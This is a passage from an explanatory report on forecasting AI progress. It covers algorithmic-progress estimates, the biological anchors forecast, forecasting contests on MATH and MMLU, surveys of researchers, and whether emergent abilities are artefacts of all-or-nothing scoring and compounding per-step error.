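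The loss measured after pretraining does not reflect these gains. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of three OpenAI models with almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127, while the reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both reasoning models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training.

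Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that Epoch's index of benchmark results rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at roughly the time that reasoning models spread. A forecaster who looked only at the loss in that period would have seen stagnation. Epoch AI's broader check, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

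### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Compute is fairly easy to estimate from chips and running times. Algorithmic progress is much harder, because new methods and larger budgets usually arrive together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate them. They began by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, using the assumption that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then described each model's capability as

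capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family use the same method but different amounts of compute, so any difference in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year's improvement in methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

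The estimated rate is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family gave a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range is 1 to 50 times a year. Their central estimate was 9 times a year when they looked at the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

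Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year.

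Over six years, the differences between such estimates become enormous.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Image networks matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | 23 times |
| Small language models, public methods (Patel and Han) | 1.9 times | 44 times |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 (a study cited by Pueyo) | 2.8 times | 510 times |
| Leading models (Epoch AI's figure in Astral Codex Ten) | 3 times | 730 times |
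| Most capable models (Ho and colleagues) | 6 times | 47,000 times |
| Models with the best methods (Ho and colleagues) | 9 times | 530,000 times |

Part of the disagreement is about scale. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3 took. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large models a great deal but small ones little or not at all. In his hypothetical example, a design that uses only part of the network for each word saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Experiments on small models would miss most of such a gain. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for this effect and assumed that the rate of progress is the same at every scale.

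The studies also measure different things. Patel and Han left out everything that happens after pretraining, while the leading models in Ho and colleagues' data include reasoning models. And any estimate based on a capability scale assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has this property. If a step near the top of Ho and colleagues' scale is a smaller improvement than one near the bottom, recent progress looks faster than it was.

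Evidence from inside an AI laboratory favours the higher figures for algorithmic progress. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a 3-fold yearly gain from algorithms would contribute a little under half of the growth in effective compute, and a 6-fold gain would contribute 58%. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so compute and algorithmic progress aren't really independent, and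 a shortage of chips would probably slow both.

### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then when somebody would be able to afford it.

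Nobody knew how much compute that was, so Cotra used reference points from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was a human lifetime. If a brain does about 10^15 operations per second, it has done about 10^24 by the age of about 30, after 10^9 seconds. The highest was evolution, with about 10^41 operations for all the nervous systems that led to humans. Other anchors fell between these and estimated the compute needed to train a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution.

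The forecast assumed that each year better algorithms would lower the requirement, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets would let a developer afford more computing power. The chance that transformative AI would be affordable by a given year was the share of the distribution below what a developer could afford that year. That chance reached 50% in the early 2050s.

In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander credits Cotra with getting the hard parts right. AI did improve mainly through more effective compute, and the forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. But Alexander thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and he traces the error to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Citing John Crox's check of a later version of the model, he writes that Cotra had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%, a tripling each year.

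Cotra's main source for that input was a study of image networks. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times fewer operations. The number needed had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of almost 70% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on such benchmarks, while nobody could yet work directly on reducing the computing power needed for transformative AI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. According to Alexander, later studies found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and the best laboratories were working on much harder tasks.

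A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. It assumes that transformative AI needs 10^12 times the effective compute of GPT-3, so the wait in years is 12 divided by the orders of magnitude gained each year. If training compute grows by a factor of 1.8 a year (0.26 orders of magnitude) and algorithmic efficiency by 1.3 (0.11), the wait is 12/0.37, or about 33 years from 2020. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows by a factor of 3 a year (0.48), the wait is about 16 years, so an error in this one growth rate can move the forecast from 2053 to 2036.

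| Algorithmic gain per year | Wait if compute grows 1.8 times a year | Wait if compute grows 3.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 33 years | 18 years |
| 3 times | 16 years | 12 years |
| 6 times | 12 years | 9 years |

The slower compute column is a reasonable average for a forecast that covers decades, because spending can't keep growing much faster than the economy. The faster one matches the early 2020s. The error in algorithmic progress shifts the forecast date by 17 years in the slower column and 6 in the faster one, so it matters more when the other inputs grow slowly. An error in the size of the gap matters less unless it is huge. If the requirement were ten times too high, the date in the original forecast would move by less than three years.

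In 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

### Objections to the anchors and the revisions

Some critics rejected the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that the number of operations in a brain is a poor guide to the number a differently built machine would need. He thought the timing depended on when people would discover the right methods, and that this date couldn't be inferred from biology. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, which is 46 years at the original forecast's growth rates, so the weights Cotra chose strongly affected the median.

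Alexander replies that the anchors fit well with how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. This is a weak test, because how far AI has to go is an impression. GPT-4 was a harder test of the lowest anchor, the lifetime figure. It took around 10^25 operations to train, ten times that figure, and didn't transform the economy. Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

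Another objection was that social pressure may have shaped Cotra's forecast. In the comments on the review, a reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed some other input to keep the date respectable. Alexander answered that she had almost no other study to rely on, and that the remaining inputs were roughly right. The reader then pointed to the 2022 revision, which shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had said these changes came mostly from further thought and conversation, and less from events.

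Cotra's revision shows that the same framework could give 2040 or 2053 without much new evidence. It doesn't show why she preferred one date to the other, and she made the change before ChatGPT made short forecasts more respectable. A forecast with several uncertain inputs is easier to judge when its author publishes both the median and the range of dates that reasonable inputs allow.

Other readers doubted that the trends would last, and expected a collapse in AI investment to cause a delay of decades. Alexander thought Google or another rich company would keep investing, and that the delay would be perhaps a year or two. In the simplified model, the delay depends on how long the collapse lasts. If training compute stopped growing permanently and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the 12 orders of magnitude would take 25 years instead of 12. The delay would be longer if researchers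 needed more chips to keep finding better algorithms.

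## 2021 to 2025: forecasting contests that measured the error

Nobody can score the biological anchors forecast yet, because its median date is in the 2050s. From 2021, several organisers collected forecasts that could be checked within a few years and compared them with the results. On language and mathematics, when the forecasters were wrong, AI had nearly always improved faster than they expected.

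### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The contest had six questions, each with $5,000 in prizes spread over four yearly deadlines. Two questions were about how much computing power countries and organisations would use. The other four were about the best score any AI system would have reached on a particular benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Contestants answered with probability distributions.

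Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, covers many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya Cotra, 2023) reports that when MMLU came out in September 2020, most models scored about 25%, no better than guessing, while GPT-3 scored 44%. Experts would score about 90%. MATH uses problems from American high-school mathematics contests, and a model has to produce the answer itself. In early 2021 the best model solved about 7%. MATH's creators found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that if this continued, larger models alone would not be enough to do well on the test.

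| Benchmark | Best score when the contest opened | Forecast for June 2022 | Result, June 2022 | Result, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 49.8% | 57.1% | about 68% | 86.4% |

The other two benchmarks tested vision. One used photographs with small alterations meant to fool a network, and the forecast of 70.4% was somewhat too high. The other used short videos of people handling objects, and the forecast of 73.0% was somewhat too low. Contestants had given both of these results a reasonable probability, whereas the results for MATH and MMLU fell far out in the tails of the forecast distributions.

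The jump on MATH came from a single system, Google's Minerva. Google had trained this large language model further on mathematical and scientific text. Minerva wrote out its working, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. Google published the result on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. According to Cotra, the best published score until then was about 7%, though the Minerva paper mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%. If Google had published two days later, the contestants' forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic against the published record.

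The size of the 2022 miss on MATH depends heavily on one date. But a good forecast allows for sudden jumps, and the contestants had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20%. The miss on MMLU depends less on timing, because Gopher had already reached about 60% before Chinchilla set the June 2022 record.

### Whether the contestants were careless

Steinhardt considered whether progress had really been surprising or the contestants had just forecast poorly. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, so people who were very unsure could not express it. Eli Lifland, a contestant with a good general forecasting record, had complained about this limit. He later estimated a 40% chance that his range would have included the MMLU result if the interface had been less restrictive. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

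Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. They used software that let them enter any probability distribution. Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was around their 75th percentile, so they had given only about a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than that.

It isn't clear that more expertise in machine learning would have helped either. In 2021 the contestants' median forecast for MATH in 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. He wrote at the time that he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. He also thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, one of whom had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

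Steinhardt concluded that the progress really was surprising. His evidence supports this in the sense that people who tried harder or knew more did no better. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have done better, because his only evidence from experts was one recorded opinion, his own, and some conversations.

### The later deadlines

After the first deadline, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, along with his reasons. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranks the crowd on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast, slightly ahead of himself. Hypermind's contestants did worst. Their range for MATH included the result, but GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was again far outside their distribution.

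Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as training on more mathematical text and better ways of getting a model to reason step by step, and found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine. He afterwards divided a gain of about 18 points as follows:

| Likely cause | Effect on the MATH score |
|---|---|
| Training on worked solutions written step by step | +8 points |
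| A bigger model | +5 points |
| A better balance between model size and data | +4 points |
| More training data in general | +2 points |
| Less specialised mathematical text than Minerva had | −1 point |

These are guesses, because OpenAI has published little about how it trained GPT-4. Steinhardt had foreseen most of the causes but forgot that bigger models usually train on more data. He also expected only some of the improvements on his list to happen, but most did. The 8 points were partly an accident, since OpenAI's researchers had trained the model on worked solutions only to make its answers easier to split into steps.

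In August 2023 the median Metaculus forecasts for the next deadline, June 2024, were about 89% on MATH and 90% on MMLU. By then Google had reported 91% on MATH, for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that specialised in mathematics and sampled many solutions, and 90% on MMLU, for Gemini Ultra. This time the forecasts were nearly right, partly because both benchmarks were close to saturation, which left little room for error. The contestants' 2021 forecast of 52% on MATH in 2025 was much less accurate. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model scored 97.3% on a 500-problem sample of the benchmark.

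### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* lists the participants as 80 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, and 89 experts on particular risks. They made, discussed and revised their forecasts over four stages. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

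By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or contests. One of them, QuALITY, tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
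| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the experts' probabilities for the four outcomes gives a figure about 65 times as high as the superforecasters'. The experts' real advantage is much smaller, because multiplying assumes the questions were independent, and better language models contributed to all four results. Across the questions in their own fields, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters.

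The superforecasters' first-round forecasts for MATH are harder to excuse. According to Steinhardt, their 95th percentile for the best score in mid-2024 was 55%, only five points above what Minerva had just achieved. He thinks they had missed the Minerva result or run out of time to use it. They had raised their forecasts by the final round, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

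The Institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either algorithm. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm.

That comparison covers all 38 questions, many about nuclear weapons, disease or energy. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A straight line would not necessarily have predicted the AI results. In 2021 the trend on MATH was nearly flat, so extending it would have produced a worse forecast than the contestants' 12.7%.

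### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. Contestants have two days to write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Both systems worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits.

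The tournament's question about this had a yes-or-no answer, so the forecasts can be given a log score, where lower is better. The superforecasters' 2.3% scores 3.8, and the experts' 8.6% scores 2.5. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.7. One question is weak evidence, but the miss was in the same direction as the other three.

Two researchers had already used the Olympiad in 2021 to test their disagreement about how AI improves. Paul Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Eliezer Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps more likely. Christiano put the chance of a gold-level result by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. If Yudkowsky's figure was 16%, the result favours him by two to one, which is weak evidence. Earlier results don't clearly support sudden jumps either. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold that year,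 although they took up to three days on some problems and needed people to translate the problems into a formal language first.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Other forecasts of AI progress in the same period were too high. Open Philanthropy, which funded Steinhardt's contest, also commissioned 111 questions on Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 and calculated the percentile of the crowd's forecast distribution at which each true value fell. These percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 if the crowd has no bias, and too many will be high if it expects too little progress.

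Prieto found no evidence of bias over all 69 questions together, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. It may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that difference was small enough to be chance. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often badly wrong, and the true value was more likely to be below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th.

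One reading is that AI does well on tests while its effects elsewhere lag. Prieto is cautious about this reading because some of the other indicators have little to do with AI. The hardware questions included the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers posted in six months depends on conference deadlines. And most questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after, too early to show much economic effect.

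The hardware result is also consistent with the evidence that forecasters underestimated AI companies. Forecasters could be too optimistic about chip prices and still underestimate how much those companies would spend on chips.

The Metaculus crowd was less accurate on questions about AI than on other subjects. The site uses a version of the log score in which higher is better and a forecast that spreads the probability evenly scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.7 on the AI questions and 2.2 on all the site's questions about quantities. Its forecasts for about two years ahead were no worse than those for less than a year ahead.

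### Surveys of researchers from 2022 to 2024

Contests attract people who like forecasting. The organisers of the 2016 survey wanted to know what AI researchers in general expected, so they repeated it in mid-2022, late 2023 and December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The Hungarian news site Portfolio covered the latest round in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows the years in which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

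| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 survey had given 2061 for the first question, so the date barely moved over six years, then jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, in November 2022. The 2022 respondents hadn't changed their long-range dates much, although the MATH and MMLU results had appeared by the middle of that year, around the time of the survey. They also underestimated progress on nearer milestones. Cotra notes that they expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or answer factual questions better than an expert using a search engine, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

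Forecasters outside the research community also began to expect general AI sooner. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

Time alone should move such dates later, because every year without the event rules out some of the earliest possibilities. If the date moves earlier in one survey after another, respondents either keep seeing evidence they hadn't expected or react to it too slowly. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because the respondents change each round. For the 2024 round, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio, the organisers think the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds its respondents.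 The results were published in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations has narrowed from about 104 years to 56, but it still makes little sense. Sarma and colleagues trust the direction of the change more than any of the dates, because the direction is the same under every definition.

### Why the forecasts were too low

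The forecasters' written reasons most clearly support the explanation that they didn't expect companies to spend so much. In the 2022 tournament, both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. According to a commenter's summary on Cotra's article, participants who argued for low figures wrote that costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, that recent growth couldn't last, that companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of training text would keep models small. The experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

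OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the model had cost more than $100 million. That figure may include more than the final training run, but the forecast for 2030 was at best close to what OpenAI had already spent.

Some scepticism about spending was justified. In 2021 Lifland doubted that the compute used in the largest training runs would keep doubling every 3.5 months, or growing almost elevenfold each year, because companies would reach the limits of their budgets. He was right, and training compute has grown much more slowly. The tournament's participants were wrong to expect growth almost to stop.

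Forecasters also neglected results that were already public. In July 2022 Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU a year later was 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt calculated someone could reach just by combining the published methods of Minerva and Chinchilla. A forecaster who took part in both contests wrote under Steinhardt's article that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score, which was still secret, for months.

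But inattention to trends can't explain the 2021 forecast for MATH, because the known trend implied slow progress. A more important reason is that a new benchmark attracts effort. Few people have tried to do well on a test before it is published, so the first scores reflect methods designed for something else. A commenter on Steinhardt's first results gave the example of LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The best score on LAMBADA rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Similarly, Google trained Minerva specifically for mathematics and science.

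GPT-4 set the 2023 record on MMLU without special training for the test, and Steinhardt had correctly predicted that general improvements in language models would matter most. Effort directed at a benchmark therefore explains little of the forecasting error on MMLU, though it explains much of the error on MATH. Such effort also doesn't guarantee progress, as the results on altered photographs showed.

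Intuitions about difficulty probably misled people as well. In 2021 Lifland doubted the crowd's forecast on MATH because the problems seemed extremely challenging and the best score was only 6.9%. The problems are hard for most people, but that is a poor guide to how hard they are for a language model trained on a great many worked solutions. They may also have been easier for people than the published figures suggested. The benchmark's creators gave computer science students one hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator, and the students scored between 40% and 90%. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on Cotra's article, looked through the problems and found that many needed only the routine use of a formula. He suspected that time pressure had held the students back.

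Habitual caution is the hardest explanation to test. Superforecasters earn their records on questions where little usually changes, and expecting little change served them well on most of the tournament's questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Cotra's article, suspected that they also deferred to one another. The experts' move towards the superforecasters on training costs is consistent with this, but the experts may just have been persuaded by arguments that turned out to be wrong.

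The same participants were far too optimistic about climate technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so a general reluctance to predict technological progress doesn't fit their record. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was about 10,000. Predicting somewhat faster progress for every technology would have improved the MATH forecasts but made these ones worse.

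## 2022 to 2025: whether new abilities appear suddenly

Between early 2021 and June 2022, the best score on MATH rose from about 7% to 50%, while the loss of new language models fell fairly smoothly. That same month, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave a name to abilities that seem to appear this way. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the smaller models' scores.

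If abilities really arrive without warning, forecasters can do little except give very wide ranges. But if the jumps come from how researchers score their tests, better measurements would have given some warning.

### The claim of emergence

Wei and colleagues collected results from several families of language models and plotted each model's score against its training compute. Typically, scores stay at the level of chance and then rise sharply as compute increases. One test asked for three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion weights). The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose at about 10^23. On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 operations or fewer scored no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23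 did much better.

Specialists could misread the flat part of such a graph. In one test, Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was wrong for the task. Chinchilla failed too. Google's PaLM then passed without a major change of design. Its training took 2.5 × 10^24 operations, about eight times as many as GPT-3's.

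Some methods also seemed emergent. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped with mathematical word problems only in models trained with more than about 10^23 operations. Wei and colleagues warned that these thresholds are not fixed for a given task, since better training data might lower them.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In 2023 the Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the models improve gradually and the scoring rule turns this into a jump in the score. Suppose an answer has k parts, such as the digits of a sum, and the model gets each part right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the first two parts right is p × p, and the chance of getting the whole answer right is p^k.

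| Chance that each part is right | Whole answer right, 5 parts | Whole answer right, 20 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

With 20 parts, raising p from 90% to 99% lifts the score from 12% to 82%. Raising p from 50% to 70% is a bigger improvement in percentage points, but the score on a test with a few hundred questions would almost certainly stay at zero.

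Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by how many characters were wrong, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more problems, even the small models scored above chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer, roughly in line with p^k. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, the other only if the model ranks the right option first. By using a suitably harsh rule, they also produced "emergence" in image networks, where nobody had reported any.

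One of Wei and colleagues' results fits this explanation, under which longer answers should appear later. GPT-3 models began to manage three-digit addition at 13 billion weights, but four- and five-digit addition only at 175 billion. The graphs also have few points. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a significant jump in arithmetic between its two largest models, but one was 13 times the size of the other, so gradual improvement between those sizes would look like a single step.

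The same arithmetic helps explain the MATH result. Suppose a typical solution had ten steps, all of which had to be right. A score of 6.9% would then mean that the model got each step right 77% of the time, and a score of 50.3% would mean 93%. That is fast progress, but the contestants saw only the final scores. If they had seen the 77% rate, they would have been less likely to treat a score of 50% as nearly impossible.

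### Thresholds that better scoring does not remove

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only an approximation, because errors in different parts of an answer aren't independent. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring rule explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that among small models, the larger ones gave the right answers more probability even though they scored no better. But they pointed out that this didn't show when scores would rise, and that scores also jump on tests where the model only has to pick a category, so it doesn't need to get several parts of an answer right.

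Schaeffer and colleagues scored multiple-choice tests with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability a model puts on the right answer. This removed the jumps they examined in LaMDA, but it didn't work everywhere. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through their training and tested them on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the right answer all began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value.

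A threshold can also come from a network's structure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) examines an artificial problem in which a model must follow a chain of references to find information. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve the problem at a given difficulty, however the answers are scored. This proves that real thresholds can exist, but not that they are common in ordinary tasks.

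A smooth loss curve isn't evidence against sudden abilities, either. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a hypothesis in which a model learns thousands of separate skills, each abruptly but at a different time. Each skill would lower the total loss only slightly, as in the earlier example of arithmetic, so the total would fall smoothly. The paper's experiments support the idea that some abilities depend on a few components. Altering a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, brought out abilities earlier than normal training would have.

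The scoring rule therefore explains most of the published jumps, and probably not all of them.

### When the user needs the whole answer

A jump created by the scoring rule can still be real for the person using the model. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails or goes to a stranger, and a program with one faulty line may not run. For such work, exact match measures what people need, so a model whose score rises from 12% to 82% has become much more useful, even though the underlying improvement was gradual.

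In *GDPval*, using a model saved money only if more than about 24% of its outputs passed. If an output has 20 parts that must all be right, each part has to be right about 93% of the time. A model that gets each part right 90% of the time would raise a firm's costs, while one at 95% would lower them. If a reviewer can correct a wrong part in a minute, as in a draft letter, partial credit is the better measure and the benefit grows gradually. How abruptly paid work is affected also depends on how many tasks are near their thresholds at the same time.

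Forecasters can use both measures. Suppose a model's reliability on each of an answer's 20 parts is 80%, 85% and 90% in three successive years. Its scores for whole answers would be 1%, 4% and 12%, and few people would predict 36% for the following year from those. Extending the trend in reliability to 95% gives that figure. But this works only if someone has measured the parts, and most published benchmarks report only the score for the whole answer.

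### Long tasks

Work done in steps follows the same formula, with k as the number of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
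| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, the number of steps at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task. A time horizon that doubles every seven months therefore requires only that the error rate halve every seven months. Scores on a test of single steps would go from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, and this apparent stagnation is the illusion in the paper's title.

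People have also used the formula to argue for pessimism. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, and one of his slides said that language models of this kind were doomed. Errors do compound, but his conclusion holds only if error rates stop falling or models can't correct themselves.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and independence matters more than one might expect. Suppose a system gets 99% of steps right on average in tasks of 69 steps. If its errors are independent, half its runs are flawless. But if it has the same 99% average and all its errors fall in one run out of ten, in which it gets 10% of steps wrong, then 90% of its runs are flawless.

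### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model, which had 32 billion weights, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn.

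Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The model did worse on the hundredth turn when the history contained more errors, plausibly because a model trained to continue text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models did better with long histories, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, which was not the case for reasoning models.

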